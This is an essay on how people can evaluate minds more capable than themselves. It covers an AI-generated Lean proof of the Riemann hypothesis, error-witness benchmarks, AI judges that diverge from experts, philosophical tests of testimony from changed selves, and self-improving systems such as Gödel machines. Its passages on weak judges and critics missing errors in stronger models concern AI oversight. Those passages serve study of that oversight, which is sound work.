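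Those few lines also rely on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts have vetted. Other theorems need far more reading. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, recently received a Lean proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a slip in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it is weaker evidence than reading the definitions.

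The division of labour works only because mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. Nobody can write "the system now has a new understanding of proofs" in Lean, so the laboratory's staff cannot use Lean's kernel to check that claim.

### The shorter proof

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 the length of the original. Another edition, meant to be more readable, has 300,000 lines according to Rubinstein and 478,000 according to Dehaye (2026) in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. Rubinstein's checks covered all 794 files of the compact edition, and six kernels accepted it.

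The text of the theorems is identical in the old and new proofs, but the proofs use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compared the versions and found that the top-level definitions matched but some lower-level ones differed. He says nobody has formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. Mathematicians can read the definitions in either version, so the lack of a formal check hardly threatens the result.

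The first proof's length was a poor guide to the difficulty of the theorem. Alpöge had announced that a written version would fill over 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke, that the real figure was about 60,000, and that he expected most of those pages to be unnecessary.

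A shorter proof isn't necessarily one that people understand. Dehaye, who once did research on the zeta function, doesn't find the new version elegant. Contributors made more than 2,000 further changes in the two days after it appeared, but these reduced the number of declarations the theorem needs by only 1.5%. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with the help of several AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, which depends on 13 numbered assumptions. The guide proves none of these outright and has to take material from the Lean code.

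### Progress in mathematics, or only more known truths

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the state of the subject after the announcement: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Whether mathematics has then progressed depends on what mathematicians are trying to do.

The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a large number of cases, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but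 that they wanted to understand it as well as know it was true.

Thurston also described how, early in his career, he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but within a few years most people had left the field. Some were advising others to stay away because he was solving its remaining problems, and his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more effort teaching other people how he thought, and the field grew.

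Several mathematicians have reacted to the AI proofs in Thurston's spirit. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari greets the Riemann proof with "Amazing!", but still tells students that understanding is the goal. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao considers a long, verified proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI. He divides the work into generating, verifying, explaining and publishing a proof, followed by "canonicalization", the stage when, as McBurnett quotes him, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Tao thinks AI is already strong at generating proofs and quickly improving at verifying them, while the later stages still need people.

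In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. They think proofs are special because a mathematician can in principle go through one alone and come to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word.

The Lean proof meets part of this demand. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checks, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the theorem. Anyone who does so must trust the checking programs, but someone who reads a long human proof also trusts their own memory and many theorems that other people proved. De Toffoli and Duede accept that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. They have a good case that the Lean proof lacks something mathematicians have usually got from proofs, but it is much less plausible that it fails to establish the theorem.

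Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even when nobody knows why. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, there is a fast and simple way to tell for certain whether a number is prime. If a number isn't prime, an easy calculation using at least one fairly small number will show it. Eric Bach later worked out that for a number of 100 digits, trying everything up to about 106,000 is enough. Other certain methods already existed, but this one depended on an unproved assumption until the hypothesis was proved in November 2026. People can now rely on the method without understanding the proof's 17 million lines.

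People may also come to understand a result later, and checking it can help. In 2019 the German mathematician Peter Scholze wrote down a proof so intricate that he wasn't sure it was right. He asked Buzzard whether it could be put into Lean (Quanta Magazine, 2021), and a team led by Johan Commelin did so. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (October 2026) described another AI proof, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, that human experts had already worked through.

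A checked proof is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, and strong evidence that whoever produced it can do something nobody could do before. But it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the mind being evaluated, so an evaluator should be careful about treating it as evidence that the mind has improved. Persiflage cannot tell how much of Alpöge's success reflects his skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing. To find out, someone would have to give the same problem to the old version of the system with the same help and the same budget.

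### Critics who look for errors

Most claims don't come with a complete proof that a computer can check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a way to compare AI models on questions that people cannot fully follow. They call this situation the post-comprehension regime, and say it has begun when the usual tests can no longer measure significant improvement and at least one of four conditions holds:

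- People cannot reliably write questions hard enough for the best models.
- There is no trusted answer key, because people cannot in practice verify a proposed answer.
- People cannot evaluate an answer as a whole.
- Labels such as "hard" stop meaning anything, because people cannot tell a difficult question from a badly posed one.

Their method relies on witnesses of error, small pieces of evidence that someone can check separately. The number 40 was a witness against the line about primes. Other examples are a test that a program fails, a mistake in one line of algebra, and two passages that contradict each other. A person who can't confirm that a 50-page proof is valid may still be able to tell whether line 12 follows from line 11.

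In each round, one model, the benchmarker, sets a question for another, the answerer. The benchmarker must first supply its own answer, which every other model may attack. If any attack succeeds, or if someone shows that the question is ambiguous or inconsistent, the question is dropped. Without this stage, a model could do well by setting questions that have no answer.

If the question isn't rejected, the answerer either answers it or gives up. Giving up counts as a loss. The benchmarker then accepts the answer or criticises it. It can object that the answer contains an error or is too obscure to check, but it has to point to the specific error or gap. After an optional debate, a panel of models not involved in the round votes on the objection. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, people decide. They rule only on the objection, and if they can't decide, the round doesn't count.

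Marro and colleagues turn the results into ratings with a relative of Elo's formula:

P(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ)

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and δ is how much harder or easier the question is than that model's usual ones. As in the benchmark scale, σ turns the result into a probability. If β is 2 and α is 0.5, the answerer has a 73% chance of winning on a question with δ at 0.5, and a 50% chance on a harder one with δ at 1.5. Nobody has to rate a question's difficulty in advance, because it is estimated from which models fail the question. Each model gets two ratings, one for answering and one for setting questions and spotting errors.

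They tried the method on mathematics with eight models, including three of the strongest from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) and much weaker ones such as GPT-3.5 and Phi-4. The ratings stayed stable when recalculated from resampled data and agreed well with the results of human-designed tests. The rankings also remained consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges.

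The agreement with older tests is encouraging, but it comes from a range where those tests still work. The experiment with weaker judges is better evidence about what happens beyond that range, because it imitates a larger gap between the judges and the models they judge.

### Surviving criticism is not being correct

Marro and colleagues state that their method can guarantee that an answer is wrong, but not that it is right. If a sound judge confirms a witness of error, the answer is wrong. If no critic produces one, the answer may still be wrong, because other critics, another judge or more time might have exposed an error. For example, a critic testing the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n would find no counterexample from 0 to 39, but the claim fails at 40.

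Surviving criticism can still be good evidence that an answer is right, depending on whether the critics miss the same errors. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are wrong, three critics examine each answer, and each critic finds 60% of the errors and never raises a false alarm. If they miss errors independently, only 6.4% of the errors will get past all three, and about 1.6% of the surviving answers will be wrong. If all three miss the same 40%, about 9% of the surviving answers will be wrong. Models trained on similar text may well miss the same errors, so adding a fourth similar critic may help less than adding a worse but very different one.

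Under the obscurity rule, an answerer loses if a judge agrees that nobody could verify its answer with reasonable effort. This is sensible when a model is bluffing, but it could also penalize a model far more capable than its judges for correct answers they can't check. The Riemann proof would have failed with any human judge who had an afternoon and no computer, but it passed in a day with Lean. Whether an answer is too obscure therefore depends partly on the tools available to check it.

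Some questions can't be settled by any piece of evidence that an evaluator could check. For example, if a model says that one poem is more moving than another, a critic can't point to a line that proves the model wrong.

### Where judges fail

Choosing between research proposals is a case of this kind, because a proposal can be free of errors and still not be worth carrying out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs, and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and about 50% for random guessing. If the best model judged each pair once, it agreed with the experts on about 55 pairs, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 25.

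Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them in November 2026, two scored near chance and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. Astra is one of the strongest models available, so a model can be extremely good at work with checkable answers and still be unable to predict which research will be valued by experts.

When models and experts disagree about a proposal, the test can't show which is right, because it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. The models may detect merits that the experts miss, but their disagreement isn't evidence of this. To find out, someone would have to carry out some of the disputed proposals and see which ones work.

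*Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for AI teachers that ran into a similar difficulty. Each system received a topic and a description of a learner, and had to produce a complete teaching video without human help. In the main round, 77 teams submitted 1,612 videos, and an AI judge scored each one from 1 to 5 for accuracy, teaching order, fit to the learner and presentation. The ten best systems advanced to a second stage, where 59 people made 246 comparisons between pairs of videos. Ten teachers, school principals and professors then ranked the final three systems.

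The AI judge identified the weak entries well, but it gave the strongest systems nearly identical scores, and its ranking of them did not match people's preferences. Staff who relied on such a judge could think a system had stopped improving when it hadn't, as Goedecke could have with chess engines.

The human ranking has limits too. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so 246 comparisons come to only five or six per pair. Nobody measured what the learners learned, which would have been too expensive at that scale. The raters judged which video would better help a particular learner, so a video that people enjoyed could have beaten one that taught more. In this case, someone could run a better check by showing the finalists' videos to students and then giving them an exam.

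### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

This kind of exam can also show whether people can learn from a machine something that no person knew. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept a pattern only if it was both teachable and new. A pattern was teachable if a weaker version of the program chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it. It was new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

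Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, without help. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions. Finally they tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues also chose the concepts because they were teachable, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's chess people could learn. Some of its play may depend on calculating more moves than any human can. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that people can learn to see some gains they couldn't perceive or describe at first. It also gives us a reason not to assume that an ability has no value for us just because no human has it yet.

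The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched the move AlphaZero preferred. They had good reason to trust its preferences because it wins games, but the evaluator of a mind stranger than AlphaZero would lack such a record. Without one, improved scores might show only that the pupils had learned to imitate the program.

The laboratory's staff could run the same experiment on themselves. Everyone would look for errors in a set of proofs. Half the staff would then take lessons from the system while the other half only practised, and everyone would try a new set. The errors should be ones the staff can confirm without the system. If the half that took lessons improves more, the system has taught them something about proofs.

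### Matching the check to the claim

| Type of claim | Available check | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| An answer meets a stated condition, such as being a factor of 8,051 | Test the condition directly | The answer is right, however anyone found it |
| A theorem is true | Run proof checkers, list the axioms, and have people read the statement and definitions | The theorem is true, whether or not anyone knows why |
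| An answer is wrong | Check a witness of error | The answer is wrong at that point |
| An answer is right, but nobody can check all of it | Have varied critics search for witnesses of error | These critics found no error in the time they had |
| One proposal or lesson is better than another | Ask judges, then compare results where possible | The judges prefer it, or it worked better where someone tried it |
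| A mind has an ability that people lack | Have it teach people, then test them on new problems | People can learn at least part of the ability |
| A mind has a deeper understanding that affects nothing people can test | None | No pass is possible, so the claim remains unproven |

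## Ask those who have changed

An outside evaluator cannot check some claims about a changed mind. If a posthuman says its life is richer than its human life was, nobody can test this the way the laboratory's staff test proofs for errors. But only the posthuman has lived both lives, so it seems natural to ask it which is better. Philosophers have defended this kind of evidence since Plato.

### The judge who knows both sides

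In Book IX of the *Republic*, Socrates divides people into those who mainly love money, honour or wisdom. Each kind says its own life is the most pleasant, so he asks who is fit to decide. He says a good judge needs experience, intelligence and skill in argument. The lover of wisdom, or philosopher, has known the pleasure of gain since childhood and enjoys honour whenever people admire his work, but the lover of money has never experienced the pleasure of understanding. Argument is also the philosopher's tool. Socrates concludes that we should accept the philosopher's ranking, which puts wisdom first and money last.

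John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). One pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. Mill thought such judges prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even if it brings more discontent. If a fool or a pig disagrees, he wrote, it is because "they only know their own side of the question".

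Critics reply that Socrates has never been a pig. Similarly, Plato's philosopher has made some money but has never devoted his life to it, so he may not know how much a merchant enjoys a good deal. Mill admitted that many people who loved poetry when young later settle for idler pleasures, but he answered that they have lost the capacity for the higher ones. This may often be true, but if Mill disqualifies everyone who prefers the lower pleasure, it means little that the remaining judges agree.

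By Mill's test, a posthuman who used to be human is a competent judge, and an ordinary human knows only one side. We would then have to accept whatever nearly all such posthumans told us. Before doing so, an evaluator should check that the witnesses meet three conditions:

- Acquaintance: they have really lived in both states.
- Memory: they accurately remember the earlier state, including how it felt.
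- Independence: the change did not itself produce the values by which they judge it.

### How witnesses fail

A posthuman enhanced before birth fails the condition of acquaintance because it has never been an ordinary human. A machine trained from scratch to replace an older one fails too. It can read everything its predecessor wrote, but it has never been in its predecessor's state.

Memory can fail even over a few minutes. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the participants did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. A posthuman comparing its life with one it led a century ago could easily make a worse mistake.

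Agar expects radical enhancement to damage memory further, because people would find their old lives too dull to be worth remembering. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that an enhancement might just as well strengthen personal memories, and that both predictions are speculation. An evaluator can prepare for either outcome by asking people to keep detailed diaries before they change.

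Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes a woman who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and prefer having had that child to having had any other. Her gladness will be sincere and fully informed, but it gives her no good reason not to wait.

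A change can also make a witness too harsh. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would then consider the book a failure and regret writing it. Similarly, if the laboratory's system has become better at noticing weak explanations, it may rate its work lower than the old version rated its own, even though the work has improved.

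### Pod people

In the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over the people of a small town while they sleep. Philosophy Now's *Body Snatchers* describes one victim, Uncle Ira, whose replacement has all his memories, gestures and tones of voice but none of the feeling. Viewers call the replacements pod people. They no longer have love, ambition or faith, and they are glad because rejection, failure and fear have gone too. They cooperate easily and urge the remaining humans to join them.

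Agar (2018), in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, argues that we shouldn't welcome becoming pod people, even if we are convinced that we will have very positive experiences afterwards. The pod people seem to be good witnesses because they remember human life, know pod life, and all prefer pod life. But Agar's rule for any transformative change is to give priority to what we now think of the future experiences and achievements over what we predict we will think of them later.

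McBain's (2014) review of *Truly Human Enhancement* explains that Agar calls many transformative changes rationally irreversible, meaning that someone who was wrong to change may no longer be able to see it. If so, a lack of complaints from people who have changed is no evidence that the change was good, because they would not complain even if it was bad.

Mill can agree with Agar about the pod people, because he wanted judges who were equally able to enjoy both ways of living. Uncle Ira's replacement remembers that Ira loved his family but cannot love them, so it doesn't qualify. This requirement also excludes some judges we might want to consult. A posthuman who now finds Mozart unbearably simple can't fairly compare Mozart with posthuman music. A better judge would still enjoy Mozart but prefer the new music.

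The film is an imperfect example because the sleeper's original body disappears, so someone might refuse just because they don't want to die and leave a copy behind. But suppose a pill removed only love and fear, left your body and memories alone, and was recommended by everyone who had taken it. Many people would still refuse, and they could reasonably say that they didn't want a life without love, however contented they would be.

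The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that people have used this reasoning to resist good changes. American anti-Communists thought that converts to Communism had been brainwashed. The reviewer imagines that Romans thought the same of early Christians, and southern segregationists of civil rights campaigners. So a person can find the changed people alien and still be wrong to refuse the change. The refusal is more convincing if the person can say what would be lost and defend its value to others, as most people could with love. A segregationist could not have defended his privileges to the people they harmed.

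### Vampires

Agar assumes that we know roughly what the pod people are like and asks whose values should count. The philosopher L. A. Paul considers cases in which we don't know what we are choosing. In *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul, 2014), the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, she imagines that all your friends have become vampires. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, and they say that life has a meaning it never had before. They can't explain what it is like, because you would have to be a vampire to know. You have one chance to join them, and you can never change back.

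Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it deeply changes who you are and what you care about. Tasting durian for the first time is transformative only in the first way. People who have never tried the fruit can't choose between durian and pineapple based on which they prefer, but that choice hardly matters. Paul thinks that becoming a vampire, having a first child, or gaining hearing after being deaf from birth is transformative in both ways. You can't work out which life you would prefer by imagining each one, and advice from friends who have become vampires is suspect because the change also altered their preferences.

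Paul thinks testimony has some value but leaves out what you most want to know. It does leave out what the new life feels like, but you can still learn other things that matter, such as how long vampires live, whether they keep their friends and whether they are kind to strangers. Your friends say they would never go back, but they have never had the chance to. Their claim would be more convincing if some had gone back for a year and then chosen to be vampires again.

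Paul's own solution is to choose according to whether you want to discover who you will become. Bykvist (2015) writes in a review of *Transformative Experience* that you would have to value the discovery whether the experience turned out to be good or bad. Valuing it that way could make the choice rational, but it can't support the claim that the change is an improvement, because you would have the same reason to become a vampire even if all vampires were miserable.

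### Why no adviser can compare every life

An evaluator might hope to avoid biased witnesses by imagining a perfect one. Some theories, close to Lewis's dispositional theory of value, hold that what is good for you is whatever you would want for yourself if you were fully informed, including about what it is like to live every life open to you. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach "unworkable", and Connie Rosati published related objections in 1995.

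Shemmer (2011) summarizes their argument in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The adviser can know how a life feels to someone living it only by taking up that person's point of view. Comparing all the lives would require taking up all these points of view at once, and some of them conflict.

The adviser could instead live the lives one after another. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's paper, distinguishes an adviser who remembers the earlier lives from one who forgets each life before starting the next. An adviser who remembers being an emperor can't learn how village life feels to someone who has never left the village. Three lives can also come in six orders, and the adviser's preference might depend on the order. An adviser who forgets judges each life afresh, but those judgments may conflict, and we would need some way to combine them.

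Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains Rosati's argument about the adviser's character. Suppose you are choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of determined insensitivity. Only a sympathetic person can fully appreciate the first life, and only an insensitive person can fully appreciate the second. An adviser who could switch completely between the two characters would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati adds that you might not care what the adviser wanted. If you hate chocolate, you have no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of you is obsessed with it.

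Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible. He suggests that a less demanding theory, which asks only what you would want if you knew everything you are capable of knowing, might survive her objections. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never err, a standard that no way of making moral judgements could meet. One commenter on Gwern's summary thinks that if some well-informed versions of you would choose one life and others another, we can say that neither life is better.

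These replies are enough for many practical comparisons. An evaluator usually has to compare only two states, not every possible life, and can accept that in some pairs neither state is better. But Rosati's problem can arise even with two. Nobody can be both a person who loves and a pod person who can't, so there may be no neutral judge between them.

Shemmer offers a more useful test, based on an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion. The adviser's information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, and he now wants his unconverted self to convert too. Shemmer thinks such advice has authority only if the adviser could in principle justify it to someone the unconverted person has good reason to trust, even if the unconverted person couldn't follow the justification himself. Otherwise, the adviser is imposing his preference.

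### Present values, or a vote among selves

Agar's rule is simple to apply, but it seems to give children bad advice. An eight-year-old who went by present values might refuse to ever give up toys. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar thinks parents should stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army because the child's adult self will be better informed. Most children want to grow up, so they have reason to accept that adult's authority. But adults who don't expect to be radically enhanced need not accept the authority of an enhanced judge who would dismiss their love for a spouse or for Jane Austen's novels.

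So the rule protects only people who weren't planning to change. Agar says adults who expect radical cognitive enhancement should judge their present choices by the information their enhanced selves will have. An enthusiast could therefore agree with all of this and still defer to the posthuman she hopes to become.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends nearly the opposite principle, that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on what you would have thought of it if you had never led it. This doesn't strictly contradict Agar, because a life can be good for the person who ends up leading it even if you have no reason now to choose it. On this principle, pod life may be good for pod people even if you are right to stay awake.

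When Pettigrew was deciding whether to adopt a child, he knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he proposes a compromise in which you treat yourself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. You score each option by how well it suits each self, multiply each score by the weight you give that self, and add up the results.

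One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for making her own decisions. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and after some time in the police she would probably value conformity more. She would then be slightly happier with her job than she would be as a conservation officer. Here are some invented scores out of 10, in which the last row gives each job the rating of the future self who would be doing it:

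| Self | Conservation | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 5 | 1 |
| Present | 7 | 3 |
| Future | 7 | 8 |

The best choice depends on the weights:

| Weight on past, present and future | Conservation | Police | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 7 | 3 | Conservation |
| One third each | 6.3 | 4 | Conservation |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 6.9 | 7.4 | Police |

Weighting the present at 100% is an extreme form of Agar's rule. If Aneri gives her past self no weight, police work wins only when her present self has less than a fifth of the weight. So two people could agree about everything that will happen to her and how she will feel, and still advise her differently.

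The calculation also assumes that a score of 8 means the same for each self. If the future police officer scored everything twice as high, her 8 would become 16, and police work would win by 6.7 to 6.3 even with equal weights. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare different selves' values at all. The problem is serious for radical enhancement, because a change that made someone wildly enthusiastic about everything would give that future self far too much influence.

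Long lives cause a similar problem. Suppose someone becomes posthuman at 40 and lives to 1,000, and every year of life gets an equal vote. The human years get only 4% of the votes, so the posthuman will nearly always win. One remedy is to give less weight to future selves who have less in common with the present one, as Parfit defended. That seems sensible, but it brings the method closer to Agar's rule, and the evaluator still has to decide how steeply the weights should fall.

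### Going one step at a time

These disagreements matter less when a change is small, because the present and future selves will agree about most things. Brennan's *Weak transhumanism* (2023) therefore suggests reaching radical enhancement through a long series of moderate ones. One generation improves its abilities a little, the new level becomes normal, and a later generation improves on that. Eventually people have abilities we would call radically enhanced, although no individual has made a radical jump.

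Brennan adds three caveats:

- A new enhancement must have only a moderate effect compared with the recipient's own starting point, or baseline.
- Evaluators should measure this baseline when the recipient is at least two years old.
- Some enhancements must therefore come before birth or in early childhood, before the recipient has a settled identity and values to lose.

He also wants long pauses between steps, with a public decision each time about whether to continue. If the only possible next step is radical, he thinks people should stop. He admits that several small steps might combine into a sudden large change, like a tipping point in the climate, but he thinks the pauses would make this risk manageable. His one exception is for people who refused enhancement and later want to catch up. They could choose a radical change after a careful assessment, much as some countries allow voluntary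 euthanasia.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, also recommends moderate steps with regular reviews, partly because the first radically enhanced people will have no role models. With small steps, each group can at least learn from people only slightly ahead of it.

Brennan's third caveat protects people from losing their identities by enhancing them before they have formed any. But someone changed before birth can't compare the two states, so the safest way to change people also leaves them least able to testify about the change. Adults who have taken one moderate step can still be good witnesses to that step, though nobody would have lived at both the beginning and the end of the series.

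Changing slowly does not guarantee a good result either. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually over long periods. Agar notes in his letter that we have reason to resist dementia even when it comes on slowly. Dementia is a fairly easy case because people usually recognise it as a loss, whereas a slow change that everyone welcomed would be harder to resist.

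### Approving every step and rejecting the end

If each of 20 generations keeps 95% of its predecessor's values, the last generation has 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original ones. At 25 years per generation, this takes 500 years.

If each generation approves any step that preserves at least 90% of its own values, all 20 steps will pass, even though the founders would have rejected the final result by the same rule. No generation has been inconsistent, because each judged by its own values. The right to stop doesn't help, since no generation wants to use it. The self-torturer ends up in agony and wishes he had stopped, but the twentieth generation may be delighted with the result.

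The 36% figure is based on the assumptions that every value is equally likely to disappear and that none returns. Suppose that half the values never change, while each generation loses a tenth of what remains of the other half. The first step still preserves 95%, but after 20 generations about 56% of the original values remain. An evaluator who is told only that a step preserves 95% of values should therefore ask which values are changing.

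Brennan accepts that people at the end of his series might care about us as little as we care about *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species. He thinks we can see this loss as part of humanity's progress, because the people who caused it were trying to improve human nature and could have stopped if things went badly. But each generation would judge how things were going by its own values. A generation that no longer cared about friendship would not see the decline of friendship as a reason to stop.

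On the other hand, values can change because people correct mistakes. Five hundred years ago, many Europeans thought it right to burn heretics. They might have voted against a future in which people tolerated heresy, but we don't think their opposition would have been a good reason to prevent it. Blackford suggests that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have blocked changes we now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos. We can't tell from the 36% figure whether the other 64% reflects wisdom or prejudice.

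It helps to know why each value disappeared. If a generation stops distrusting left-handed people because it finds that they are no more dishonest than anyone else, the same evidence could have changed the founders' minds. If it stops valuing friendship because a genetic change has removed loneliness, perhaps no discovery would have persuaded the founders. The second change isn't necessarily bad, but calling it a correction requires further argument.

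Each generation should record its reasons for change and compare itself with the founders as well as its parents. Conflict with the founders' values should not be enough to block a change, since that would preserve the founders' mistakes. But a large difference from those values that nobody can explain is a good reason to pause.

### Signs of informed approval

People can approve of a change because they have discovered something good, or because they have merely adapted to whatever happened to them. No single sign separates the two, but several make informed approval more likely:

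- The witnesses can describe what they lost in terms that unchanged people accept, and their descriptions match diaries and other records from before the change.
- They can still enjoy or care about some of the old goods, and prefer the new ones anyway.
- They criticise some changes and some parts of their own. If they would praise any change at all, their praise is like a fuel gauge stuck at "full".
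- Some of them have gone back to the old state, and from there they still want to change.
- They wanted this kind of change in their values beforehand. Pettigrew's character Giang, for example, takes everything seriously but would like to value frivolity a little more.
- Someone whom unchanged people have good reason to trust can follow the witnesses' reasons.
- The change was not designed to produce approval. A drug that makes people contented with everything will also make them contented with having taken it.

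The pod people fail nearly all of these tests. Someone who gained hearing as an adult would pass most of them if she sometimes missed the silence but still chose to keep the implant after switching it off for a month. Passing doesn't guarantee that a witness is right, though, and a witness who fails may have discovered something that nobody else can yet appreciate.

The laboratory's staff can run a test that Paul's vampires could not, because they have kept the old version of their system. Suppose they show it 50 pairs of explanations, one from each version, without saying which is which. If the old version mostly picks its own, the staff learn little, since it may have missed what is better about the others. But if it picks the new version's explanations at least 35 times, which would happen by chance in only about one in 300 such tests, then a judge whose values the change did not produce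 has favoured the new version.

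## When the system judges its own changes

The laboratory's old version could judge the new version's explanations because both already existed. A system that revises itself may have to judge the new version earlier, when it is only a proposed change to the program and has not done anything. The new version may also be a better mind than the system judging it. The blog commenter of 2011 thought a mind could evaluate only its equals, which would make this judgment impossible.

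### Predicting success without predicting moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their moves apart, so his guess at either player's next move is whatever looks best to him. But he expects a game between them to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The game could prove him wrong, so his belief has content even though he can't predict the moves.

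He gives a more ordinary example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that they will arrive. To predict that, he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

One reader pointed out that there is nothing strange about predicting an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. We can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary master because his record shows that he can. But we can't predict the results of a mind that doesn't exist yet in the same way, because it has no record.

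When a system has no track record, its design can sometimes serve as evidence instead. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be good at it. A system considering a new version of itself can likewise read the new program.

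Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made this kind of reasoning a research problem in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calling it Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a system has to reason about its smarter successor's actions in abstract terms, because if it could predict them in detail it would already be as smart as the successor. The usual theory of rational choice is little help because it describes a reasoner that would never need to trust anyone else's calculations. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

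Fallenstein and Soares studied systems that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They thought real systems were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a theoretical design for a self-improving system of this kind. The machine starts with one program that interacts with its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, which defines success, for example as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

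The proof searcher tries possible rewrites until it proves that making one now would bring higher utility than leaving the program alone. The machine then makes the change, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program alone would mean continuing to search, so the proof has to show that this rewrite is better than waiting for another. The proof also has to account for all the later rewrites this one would lead to.

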